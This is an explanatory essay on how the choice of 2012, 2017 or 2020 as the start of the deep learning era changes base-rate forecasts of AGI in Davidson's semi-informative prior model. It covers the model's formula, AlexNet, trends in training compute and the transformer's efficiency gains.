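# Choosing 2012, 2017 or 2020 as the start of the deep learning era when forecasting AGI

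## How a start date enters a forecast of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Nobody has built it, and forecasters disagree widely about when anyone will. Some estimate how much computation training it would take and when somebody will be able to afford that much. Others survey researchers or follow prediction markets. A smaller group starts from a base rate, which draws on how long people have been trying and how often efforts of this kind succeed.

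A base-rate forecast of AGI counts the years of attempts that have failed so far, so it needs a start year. Historians usually date the field of artificial intelligence to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gives seventy years without AGI. But most of today's AI comes from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which took over the field much more recently. A forecaster might therefore start the count in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest, or in 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Another option is 2020, when OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3 and published scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for predicting a model's error from its size, data or computation. A later start date shortens the record of failure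 and so raises the estimated probability of AGI soon. The size of that increase can be calculated, but it is harder to decide whether the later date is justified, because all three years are well known due to the progress that followed them.

### A forecaster in isolation

The arithmetic comes from Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a March 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson takes what forecasters call the outside view, predicting from the record of similar efforts without judging how close today's systems are to AGI. Open Philanthropy also published a shorter summary without most of the mathematics.

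Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and then receives one bulletin a year. Each bulletin lists the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computation they used, and states that AGI does not yet exist. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI by some later year. He mostly uses 2036, because Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, had written in 2016 that he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%.

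The isolated forecaster knows that a serious scientific field has AGI as a central aim, that such fields have often reached ambitious goals within decades, and that technologies that transform all of working life are rare. Her answer is a prior, a probability held before a given body of evidence comes in, and other evidence can then change it. Davidson's central estimate is about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

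One objection to the whole approach is that AGI has no precedent, so historical analogies have limited value. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) raise it in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, and Davidson partly concedes it, calling each of his arguments from analogy fairly weak. The review also found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years, with the markets and the computing models now centred on the 2030s. Those methods use evidence that the isolated forecaster lacks, so the disagreement alone does not show that her prior was bad, but it does show how much a person may have to revise it.

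### Four inputs

Davidson models the search for AGI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. A trial is a unit of effort that might have produced AGI. In the simplest version of the model, each trial is a calendar year, and the same is true below unless stated otherwise.

The start date determines which trials a forecast counts. Davidson defines it as a time before which the failure to develop AGI "tells us very little about the probability of success after that time". The forecast counts each year without AGI from then on as a failure and ignores earlier years. The period beginning at the start date is a regime, within which the unknown chance of success per trial stays the same. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, explains that the absence of AGI before 1956 carries little information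 if nobody was seriously trying to build it.

Next comes the first-trial probability, written 1/N: the chance that the very first trial of the regime succeeds. It expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried. Davidson estimates it from four groups of comparable cases. He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a scientific field set out to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and derives a conservative figure of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society suggest something below 1/130. A third group, the other ambitious technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020, caps the figure at around 1/100, since a higher one would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs if applied to all of them. Data on famous mathematical conjectures, the comparison he trusts least, give about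 1/170. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a best guess of 1/300. (Epoch AI's guide reports the best guess as 4%. That figure is the probability of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.)

The remaining input, the number of virtual successes, determines how quickly the estimated chance of success falls as trials fail. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred trials then fail. With one virtual success, the chance for the next trial drops to 1/200. With ten, it drops only to 1/110, because more virtual successes represent greater initial confidence about the difficulty. Davidson finds values between 0.5 and 1 reasonable and mostly uses 1, as do the calculations from here on. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N means even odds of success within the first N − 1 trials. For yearly trials, a first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore gives a median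 of about 300 years of work.

### From Laplace's rule to a working formula

The method descends from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that an event has a constant but unknown chance of occurring in each trial, and treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. If the event has failed to occur in n trials, his rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it will occur in the next one, as if the observer had already seen one success and one failure before the record began.

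With a start date of 1956, 64 years count as failures by the end of 2020, so the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021. If AGI doesn't arrive that year, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that AGI arrives at some point in the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 20%.

This estimate is too high because Laplace's rule starts with too high a probability of success. Before any failures, it gives a probability of 1/2 that the first trial succeeds. With one-year trials, the Dartmouth participants would have had to assign a 50% probability to AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Hardly any ambitious research project justifies that much confidence. The ten-year probability also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials. The 64 failures by 2020 reduce the effect of the initial optimism but don't eliminate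 it.

Davidson's remedy is to keep Laplace's machinery and replace the 1/2 with 1/N. The derivation takes a few lines.

Start with one virtual success and N − 1 virtual failures. The first-trial probability is the share of successes among these, which is 1/N. (In technical terms, Davidson replaces Laplace's flat distribution over the unknown chance with a beta distribution.) Each real failure adds one to the failures and leaves the lone success as it was. After n failed trials, then,

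chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + n).

The next trial therefore fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it does, the one after fails with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. To find the chance that m further trials all fail, multiply the m fractions together. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and what remains is (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

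chance of success within m more trials = m/(N + n + m − 1).

Davidson gives the first of these two expressions, and the second follows from it. The second reproduces his results for n = 64 failures and m = 16 years to 2036. It gives 16/81, or 20%, with Laplace's value of N = 2; 16/179, or 8.9%, with N = 100; and 16/379, or 4.2%, with N = 300.

The formula also accounts for the unit of time through the first-trial probability. A forecaster who switches from years to months has twelve times as many trials but should also reduce the first-trial probability to about a twelfth, so the two changes almost entirely cancel out. Laplace's rule doesn't allow this adjustment because it fixes the first-trial probability at 1/2 for every unit.

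### 1956 against 2000

The start date enters the formula only through n. Moving it later by some number of years subtracts that number from the denominator, and the effect depends on how large the denominator was.

Davidson's main alternative to 1956 is 2000. By his reckoning that was roughly the first year in which a buyer with $1 billion could have bought machines capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is the median estimate of his colleague Joe Carlsmith for the computing power needed to match the human brain. On this view earlier researchers were working with hopelessly underpowered equipment, and their failure was no guide to what would happen once the equipment caught up. He also tries 1945, the date of the first digital computer, and 1650, around when philosophers first tried to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. His probabilities of AGI by 2036, given none by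 the end of 2020, are these:

| First-trial probability | Start in 1650 | Start in 1945 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 3.7% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 3.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 2.3% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 removes 44 failures from the record. At 1/50, the denominator falls from 129 to 85 and the probability rises from 12% to 19%. At 1/300, the denominator falls from 379 to 335 and the probability rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%. The second change is smaller because someone who expected AGI to take three centuries of work would not be much surprised by a few decades of failure, so excluding those decades changes her forecast little. Even a start date at the end of 2020, with no failures, would raise the probability at 1/300 only to 16/315, or 5.1%.

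Under Laplace's rule, which assumes a first-trial probability of 1/2, the same change of start date raises the probability from 20% to 43%. Much of this effect comes from the 1/2, so anyone who uses that value will wrongly conclude that the forecast depends almost entirely on the start date.

The formula contains N and n only as a sum, so a lower initial probability has the same effect as more observed failures. Davidson gives the example of two people, one who began at 1/10 and has seen ten failures, and one who began at 1/20 and has seen none. Both now give the next trial 1/20, and both will update identically from then on. By the same reasoning, a count from 2000 at 1/300 is equivalent to a count from 1956 at 1/256, which is an ordinary difference of opinion. But a count from 2000 at 1/50 is equivalent to a count from 1956 at 1/6. Davidson thinks anything above 1/50 is hard to justify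 for 1956, and 1/6 is far above that. The case for the 19% therefore depends on the argument for ignoring the years before 2000.

Tom Davidson's "Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines" keeps the first-trial probability fixed when it moves the start date, although its best guess of 1/300 came from considering a field at its founding. A forecaster could argue that the first year of a better-equipped era deserves a higher probability. If she raises that probability and also moves the date, the two changes reinforce each other, so she ought to defend each one separately.

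The start date matters more when a trial is not a year. Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. Because the number of AI researchers has been growing faster than is typical of a research field, this definition produces more trials since 1956, so a late start date removes more failures. Starting the count in 2000 raises his high-end estimate for 2036 from 15% to 25%, and his central one from 8% to 10%. Another version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest training compute to date, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In one variant, counting begins only when a training run first uses as much computation as a human brain would need for two weeks, about 10^21 operations. GPT-3 used about 300 times that amount, so very few trials had failed by 2020, and the late start raises this variant's estimate from about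 12% to about 17%. Davidson had therefore already tried a very recent start date, which he set by an amount of computation rather than by anything a neural network had done.

For very early start dates, Davidson weighted each year by the amount of technological progress in it. Counting each year since 5000 BC as one trial lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 to 0.22%, but this treats a year of the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. With Davidson's weighting, the seven millennia before 1956 count as 139 modern years, and the probability is 3.1% for a first-trial probability of 1/300. A forecaster who doubts that the years before 2012 should count either fully or not at all can use the same method. A start date is the crudest form of this weighting, since it gives earlier years a weight of zero and later years a weight of one.

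A forecaster can divide the weight among several start dates rather than commit to one. Davidson's central estimate puts 85% of the initial weight on an early start date and 15% on a late one. His high-end estimate puts 80% on late dates.

### What the isolated forecaster may not know

Davidson did not test 2012, 2017 or 2020 as start dates, and his rules of evidence seem to exclude them. He leaves out all evidence from the achievements and methods of AI research, including extrapolations of progress, comparisons between AI systems and people, and AI researchers' opinions about timelines. He leaves out even the modest claim, in 2021, that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the best systems were still some way off.

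Davidson excludes the results of AI research from his starting point so that a person can later adjust it for how AI is actually going without counting those results twice. He lists this exclusion as a weakness of his approach, because some people regard those results as the most important evidence available.

The person in isolation would not have heard of AlexNet's victory (2012), the transformer (2017), or GPT-3 and the scaling laws (2020), because these are an achievement, a method and research results. Anyone who puts those years into Davidson's formula is extending his method to cases he did not endorse.

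He applies his own rules a little loosely. They also exclude estimates of the computation that AGI requires, but the case for 2000 relies on something close to such an estimate, because the date when brain-sized computing became affordable matters only if AGI needs roughly that much computing. He also uses biological estimates to set his compute trials, and admits that this departs somewhat from the spirit of the report.

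Davidson also allows a later start date, in response to the objection that AI research builds on itself and so AGI had practically no chance of arriving in 1957, whatever his formula implies. He replies that a forecaster who thinks the first ten years were hopeless can start in 1966, though he concedes that the true chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero that year. He also compares his formula with models in which AGI requires several steps. The two approaches agree to within a factor of two after 20 to 50 years of research, provided the forecaster claims no knowledge of how many steps remain. This supports using the formula for a regime that began in 1956. A regime that began in 2017 or 2020 is too recent for this agreement to apply, unless steps completed in earlier decades still count towards the total.

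A later start date can be legitimate, but it needs the right kind of justification. Three questions help show whether a proposed date has one.

Davidson's definition can be used to test a start date by asking whether the failures before it were uninformative. A failed year is uninformative if we would have expected it whether AGI later proved easy or hard under the new conditions. Someone who believes that computing power was the bottleneck can say this of research in the 1970s. This is harder to say for someone who believes that the obstacle was a missing idea, because researchers in the 1970s might have had the idea and did not. A spectacular advance in the proposed start year shows that the new approach worked better than the old ones, but not whether the old ones ever had a chance of success.

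The isolated forecaster could notice a break in the trend of research inputs without hearing of any results, because her yearly bulletin covers researchers, money and computation. For example, she would have seen that spending on computation for the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, according to Davidson. But a forecaster who measures trials in training compute has already counted extra trials for those years. If she also restarts the count because of the same growth, she needs to explain what the restart adds.

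Start dates differ in whether anyone could have named them at the time. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop announced their ambition in a written proposal before they met, though even the choice of 1956 may owe something to hindsight. Anyone with a price trend for computers and an estimate of the brain's computing power could have picked 2000. People singled out other years only after they had seen what followed. A forecaster who starts the count in 2012 because of what neural networks did over the next decade, and then raises the resulting probability of AGI because of that progress, uses the same evidence twice.

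## 2012: AlexNet and neural networks trained on graphics processors

The argument for 2012 begins with a contest in labelling photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million images sorted into roughly 22,000 categories by workers recruited online. The contest ran yearly from 2010 to 2017 on part of the collection, with 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million labelled images for training and another 150,000 for testing. Each program made five guesses per image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

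The early winners relied on features designed by people. Programmers wrote procedures that described an image by, say, its local edges and colours, and a learning algorithm used those descriptions to tell the categories apart. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto entered a neural network that learned its own features from the raw pixels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, now called AlexNet after the paper's first author. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters in eight layers. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image, and the last three combined the results into a score for each category.

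Krizhevsky and colleagues ran the 1.2 million training images through the network about ninety times. After every batch of 128 images, they adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were sold for playing video games. Neither card had enough memory for the whole network, so the team put half of it on each.

The Toronto entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the full ImageNet collection. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave an error of 16.4%, the figure many histories give, and a single network had an error of 18.2%. Even the single network's error was eight points lower than the runner-up's, while the winning error had fallen by less than three points from 2010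 to 2011. According to ImageNet's analysis, the Toronto entry also beat the runner-up on nearly all of the 1,000 categories, so its lead didn't come from a few easy ones.

### Old methods, more data and faster hardware

Most of the techniques behind AlexNet were decades old. It learned through backpropagation, an algorithm that computes how much each connection in a network contributes to the error. Several groups discovered backpropagation independently, and it caused great excitement in the 1980s. Convolutional networks go back to a 1980 design by Kunihiko Fukushima, and by 1990 Yann LeCun and his collaborators had trained one with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

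In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues explain why these methods then disappointed people for twenty years. Networks with many layers were hard to train, and many researchers concluded that the task was too difficult. Krizhevsky and colleagues argue that deep networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". Until shortly before 2012, labelled image collections held tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet had millions, and graphics processors, which carry out many simple calculations at once, made it practical to train a large network on them.

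A few of AlexNet's ideas were recent, though. Its artificial neurons had a simpler response than the traditional kind, and in a small test, a network built with them reached the same training error six times faster. The team wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. They also used dropout, a technique from earlier in 2012 that switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step. Without it, the network fit its training images too closely.

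The reasons for AlexNet's success matter for the choice of start date, because the earlier failures of neural networks are easier to discount if they came from a shortage of data and hardware than if they came from a shortage of ideas. AlexNet's creators gave more of the credit to data and hardware, but ideas plainly contributed too.

### The case for 2012

The strongest evidence for a new regime is how quickly researchers abandoned the old methods. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that none of the contest's entries used deep learning in 2010 or 2011, one did in 2012, and nearly all did by 2014. The organisers call 2012 a "turning point" in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The winning error rate kept falling, to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A trained person's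 error rate on the same task is about 5%. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

Neural networks were unfashionable in computer vision before AlexNet. According to the 2017 prologue, the field's leading conference had recently rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Within a year or two of the contest, most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were soon using them widely.

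*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes a shift to deep learning in speech recognition similar to the one in image recognition. By 2012, four of the leading speech recognition laboratories had jointly endorsed deep learning. A general procedure for learning from examples was replacing methods that experts had developed separately in different fields. That makes the AlexNet result more relevant to AGI than a record on one benchmark would be.

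Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 systems, attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, with development budgets rising two- to threefold a year.

A new regime requires a change in the chance that a year of research will produce AGI. It is reasonable to suspect such a change when a field's methods, equipment and budgets all change within a few years. A forecaster who thinks hand-designed systems could never have led to AGI has a reason to disregard the years researchers spent on them.

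### How fast training compute grew

The best-known figures supporting the idea of a new era come from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The researchers selected fifteen well-known systems that had used a lot of computation for their time and estimated the training compute of each. They counted the operations directly where they could. Otherwise they multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time, assuming the processors ran at about a third of their capacity. For AlexNet the two methods gave 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 operations. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

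A later addendum added ten older papers, extending the record back to 1959. For these papers, OpenAI aimed only to get the order of magnitude right. Before 2012 the doubling time was about two years, close to the pace at which computer chips were improving.

OpenAI's main claim was that compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. Epoch AI now estimates that AlphaGo Zero used 6.5 × 10^20 operations, only about 1,400 times AlexNet's total. But growth was still rapid if measured from AlexNet to Google's translation system of September 2016, which used 6.6 × 10^21 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 14,000 times as many as AlexNet used four years earlier, or a doubling every three and a half months.

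Sevilla and colleagues used a much larger sample, 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022, and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over time, once with a break at 2010 and once with a break at 2012. The table compares their results with OpenAI's results and Epoch AI's later revisions, with yearly growth rates converted into doubling times.

| Analysis | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
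|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, break at 2012 | about 2 years | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, break at 2010 | 21.3 months | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, break at 2012 | 19.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2010 to May 2024 | – | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2010 to September 2025 | – | 5.4 months |

The change of pace is well established. With the break at 2010, the 95% range for the doubling time is 16 to 31 months before the break and 5.0 to 6.2 months after it. The date is much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump, and starting the new era in 2012 instead of 2010 made almost no difference. They attribute OpenAI's estimate of faster growth to the shorter period it covered and to its treating all systems as one trend.

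They also proposed a further era beginning in late 2015 with the first version of AlphaGo, when large companies started training some models with about a hundred times more compute than expected from the existing trend. The compute of these models then doubled roughly every ten months. This finding is less certain because it depends on sixteen models, which the researchers picked out by eye before choosing a statistical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

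When Epoch AI revisited the question in 2024 with three times as many estimates, it dropped that category and tracked the ten largest models at each point in time. It mainly found that their growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. For notable models as a whole, adding a break after 2010 did not reliably fit the data better than a single steady trend. Epoch's latest regression, on 428 models, gives growth of 4.7-fold a year since 2010. The compute record therefore gives forecasters good grounds for a start date around 2010 to 2012, but rather weak grounds for 2015 or 2016.

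### Earlier wins and a longer effort

Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 to 2012 because other groups had already done most of what made AlexNet famous. Researchers were training convolutional networks on graphics processors by 2006. In 2009 another group used such processors to train a network with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet had. Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland set records on handwritten digits in 2010 and 2011 with deep networks, and won a contest in recognising traffic signs. In 2010 a neural language model outperformed all its competitors on a standard test built from *Wall Street Journal* text. Speech researchers had mostly accepted deep learning before the 2012 contest. AlexNet didn't set a record for computation either, since Epoch AI lists a system from July 2012 that used slightly more. Later work often assumes the 2010 date, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers*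 (2025) does.

OpenAI describes the use of graphics processors in machine learning as uncommon before 2012, while Sevilla and colleagues say it was already common for large models in 2010. Their examples come from a handful of groups, which shows that the technique was available but not that most researchers used it. The disagreement matters little for a base-rate forecast, because moving the start from 2012 to 2010 adds only two years without AGI.

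A more serious objection is that 2012 may mark the end of a long effort. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the 1980s, but a quarter of a century or more passed before AlexNet used them to win the ImageNet competition. Since today's systems still learn by backpropagation, one could say that the attempt to reach AGI by training neural networks began in the 1980s. AlexNet would then be a milestone, and the wait for it would be evidence of how slowly this research produces results. Counting from 2012 excludes those decades of work while including the progress that came from them.

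The argument that earlier researchers never had a fair chance, because they lacked data and computing power, is convincing for image recognition but less so for AGI. Nobody knows how much of either AGI requires, and AlexNet's equipment may also have been far too weak for it. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they still had "many orders of magnitude to go" to match the part of the human visual system that recognises objects. AlexNet used about one two-thousandth of the 10^21 operations at which Davidson's brain-based variant starts counting. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first notable system to pass that threshold was a version of AlphaGo in January 2016. On this measure, someone who disregards the years before 2012 because computers were too weak should also disregard the next four.

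Another objection to 2012 is that the ImageNet contestants may not have been attempting general intelligence. No program for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories was going to turn into AGI, so the contest entries hardly count as trials. Defenders of 2012 can answer that a trial is a year of the whole field's work, and some of that work did have general aims. By 2013 DeepMind, a London company whose founders wanted to build general intelligence, was training a network of the same broad type as AlexNet to play video games, with less than a hundredth of AlexNet's compute. But if a year counts because some researchers were aiming at general intelligence, then 1956 counts too, since the Dartmouth workshop had that aim, and 2012 loses much of its advantage as a start date.

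### What 2012 requires of a forecaster

Whether the failures before 2012 are evidence about how hard AGI is depends on which researchers failed. For the minority who worked on neural networks, the shortage of data and computing power is a good explanation, and it would have held them back whether AGI was easy or hard to reach by that route. The rest of the field took notice of neural networks in 2012, but this explanation supports a slightly earlier start date, because ImageNet dates from 2009 and suitable graphics processors were older still.

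Most AI researchers in those decades used other methods. To set their failures aside as well, a forecaster has to believe that those methods could not lead to AGI and that deep learning might. That belief may be correct, but Davidson's isolated forecaster is supposed to make her estimate without judging which technical approach leads to AGI.

She would at least have seen the change in inputs. Using only the 20 systems published between 2010 and 2016, Sevilla and colleagues estimate a doubling time for training compute between 3.9 and 8.5 months, already well below the old range. Her bulletins could have shown the break within about six years, even if they never mentioned what the networks could do.

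Still, research results influenced this record. Sevilla and colleagues chose their systems partly for high citation counts, historical importance or record performance, so their trend describes the inputs to successful research. Later, people were willing to spend more because deep learning was working, which caused much of the growth. But the growth before September 2012 cannot have been a response to AlexNet. Epoch AI's list for 2010 begins with a vision system that used 3.5 × 10^14 operations, and by June 2012, three months before the contest, the Toronto group had trained an ImageNet network with nearly 800 times as many. The isolated forecaster would probably have chosen 2010 based on inputs alone.

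## 2017: the transformer

After AlexNet, neural networks spread through the field, but researchers still built different networks for different kinds of data. They used convolutional networks for images. For text and speech they mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a running summary from each item to the next. The most common was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997.

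Recurrent networks are slow to train because they can't process the tenth word of a sentence until they have finished the ninth, which leaves most of a graphics processor idle. Information from an early word also has to survive every update in between to reach a late one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) proposed a network without recurrence, called the transformer. It relies on an operation called attention, which lets each word in a sentence draw directly on every other.

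### What attention computes

For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, using matrices that it learns in training. Loosely speaking, the query describes what information would be useful at that position, the key describes what kind of information the word offers, and the value is the information itself. Stacking the lists for all the words gives three matrices, Q, K and V. The output is

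Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing too large when the lists are long. Softmax turns the scores for each word into positive weights that sum to 1, and multiplying by V then gives a weighted average of the values.

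In this example with invented numbers, the words are "river bank flooded" and d = 4. The query for "bank" is (2, 1, 0, 0), and the keys for the three words are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0). The scores are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to each of these powers, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides by the total of 11.11. The weights are therefore 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the values are the single numbers 10, 0 and 5, the output for "bank" is 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 0 + 0.090 × 5 = 7.1. Most of the weight falls on "river", which helps the network distinguish a riverbank from a bank that lends money. In the original transformer, each value was a list of 64 numbers, and each layer ran eight of these calculations in parallel.

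Computing the output for "flooded" doesn't require the output for "bank", so a processor can work on all the words at once. A recurrent layer takes n sequential steps to process n words, while an attention layer takes a fixed number however long the text is. But the work of comparing every word with every other grows with the square of the text's length. Attention also doesn't account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a signal for each word's position.

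The parallelism applies to training, when the correct translation is already available, so the network can predict all of its words at once. Later words are hidden from earlier positions. When a transformer produces a new translation, it still generates one word at a time.

"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on translation, using BLEU, a score that measures overlap with human translations. The larger of the paper's two main models scored 28.4 from English to German, against 26.4 for the best earlier system, which averaged several networks. From English to French it scored 41.8, against an earlier best of 41.3. It trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 processors. The smaller model trained for twelve hours and still beat every earlier English–German system. The paper estimates that training the larger model took 2.3 × 10^19 operations, about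 an eighth of what the best version of Google's recurrent system had needed for German.

### The case for 2017

A transformer can process almost any data that can be split into a sequence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) describes it as the dominant architecture for language and a widely adopted one for images. Language models trained on computer code also use it, and DeepMind built its protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 largely from attention layers.

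One objection to 2012 is that a program for sorting photographs was hardly an attempt at general intelligence. Defenders of 2017 can answer that the transformer worked on many kinds of data, so an improvement made for one purpose often helped with others, and a company could put most of its budget into a single large model. This brought separate lines of research closer to a single effort at general capability. A year of that effort might well be more likely to produce AGI than a year of work on separate specialised systems, and a new regime requires such a change in the yearly chance of AGI.

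Research efforts took several years to merge around the transformer. In 2017 it had worked well on two language tasks, translation and analysing the grammar of English sentences. Its best-known successes with images, code and proteins came in 2020 and 2021. A forecaster who cares about this merging therefore has at least as good a reason to start in 2020 as in 2017.

### How much the architecture contributed

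Researchers usually express the value of a new design as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old design needs ten times as much training compute to reach the same performance, the gain is 10.

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain from published results for about 230 language models, 103 of them transformers. They fitted a scaling law to the models' errors on standard texts, with an extra term for whether a model was a transformer. Their median estimate was a 7.2-fold gain, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the usual pace, but the 95% range runs from 3.3 to 45.7. They also cite an earlier comparison on English–French translation, in which a transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system with 1/61 of the compute.

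Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments instead in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, all below 30 million parameters, on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They also trained a "retro" transformer without four later refinements. They then fitted a power law to each design's best results to describe how the avoidable part of the error falls as training compute increases.

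The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to transformers therefore improved scaling substantially, and later refinements to the transformer added little. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The exponents imply that this gap grows by a factor of about 1.9 each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. By extending the curves, Gundlach and colleagues estimate an efficiency gain of about 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017 and 352 times at those of 2023. They attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could identify up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

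The two larger figures are much less certain than the two measured ones. The team's main analysis estimated a total gain of 3,360 from all innovations. When they varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, that estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 with the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range, and from 17 to 2.16 million without that restriction. They also acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

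Several people responded in 2026. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on the earlier estimate, finds it plausible that the gain grows with scale but objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude from such small experiments. Ho also suspects that better training data explains much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. Experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* support this for 2019 to 2025, with a gain of 12.0 from data and 3.7 from changes to the models. All of those models were transformers, so the experiments don't measure the effect of the 2017 switch to transformers, though the result fits the finding that later refinements mattered less.

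Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the role of scale by treating mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain. Other studies found 7- to 20-fold gains that increase with compute. If Gundlach and colleagues did understate the role of scale, the transformer was not the only design change whose value grew with it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* instead calls the transformer a huge step and guesses that all later changes to the core algorithm have added less than a factor of ten. But it draws heavily on the LSTM experiments, so it adds little independent support.

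### Earlier attention and later rivals

Translation researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014. "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) cites earlier uses of self-attention, which relates parts of the same text to one another, for reading comprehension and summarisation. The paper's new contribution was a translation network that relied on attention alone.

Recurrent networks have since closed much of the gap with transformers. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found a way to train them in parallel. They treat the network's successive states as the unknowns in one large system of equations, guess all of them at once and then correct the guesses together. Three rounds of correction were enough. A team at Apple used this method to train recurrent language models of about 7 billion parameters and compared them by perplexity, which is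 lower when a model predicts text better. A modified LSTM scored 9.16, slightly better than a similar-sized transformer at 9.55. Mamba2, a state-space model with simpler recurrence, did best at 8.62.

This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that an LSTM needs hundreds of times more compute than a transformer. The most likely explanation is that the two studies tested different things. Gundlach and colleagues used a single plain LSTM layer of the kind available in 2012. Danieli and colleagues simplified the LSTM and used it to replace only the attention layers of a modern transformer. Some of the gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured may therefore come from parts of the transformer other than attention. The Apple comparison is also limited because all four models scored close to random guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

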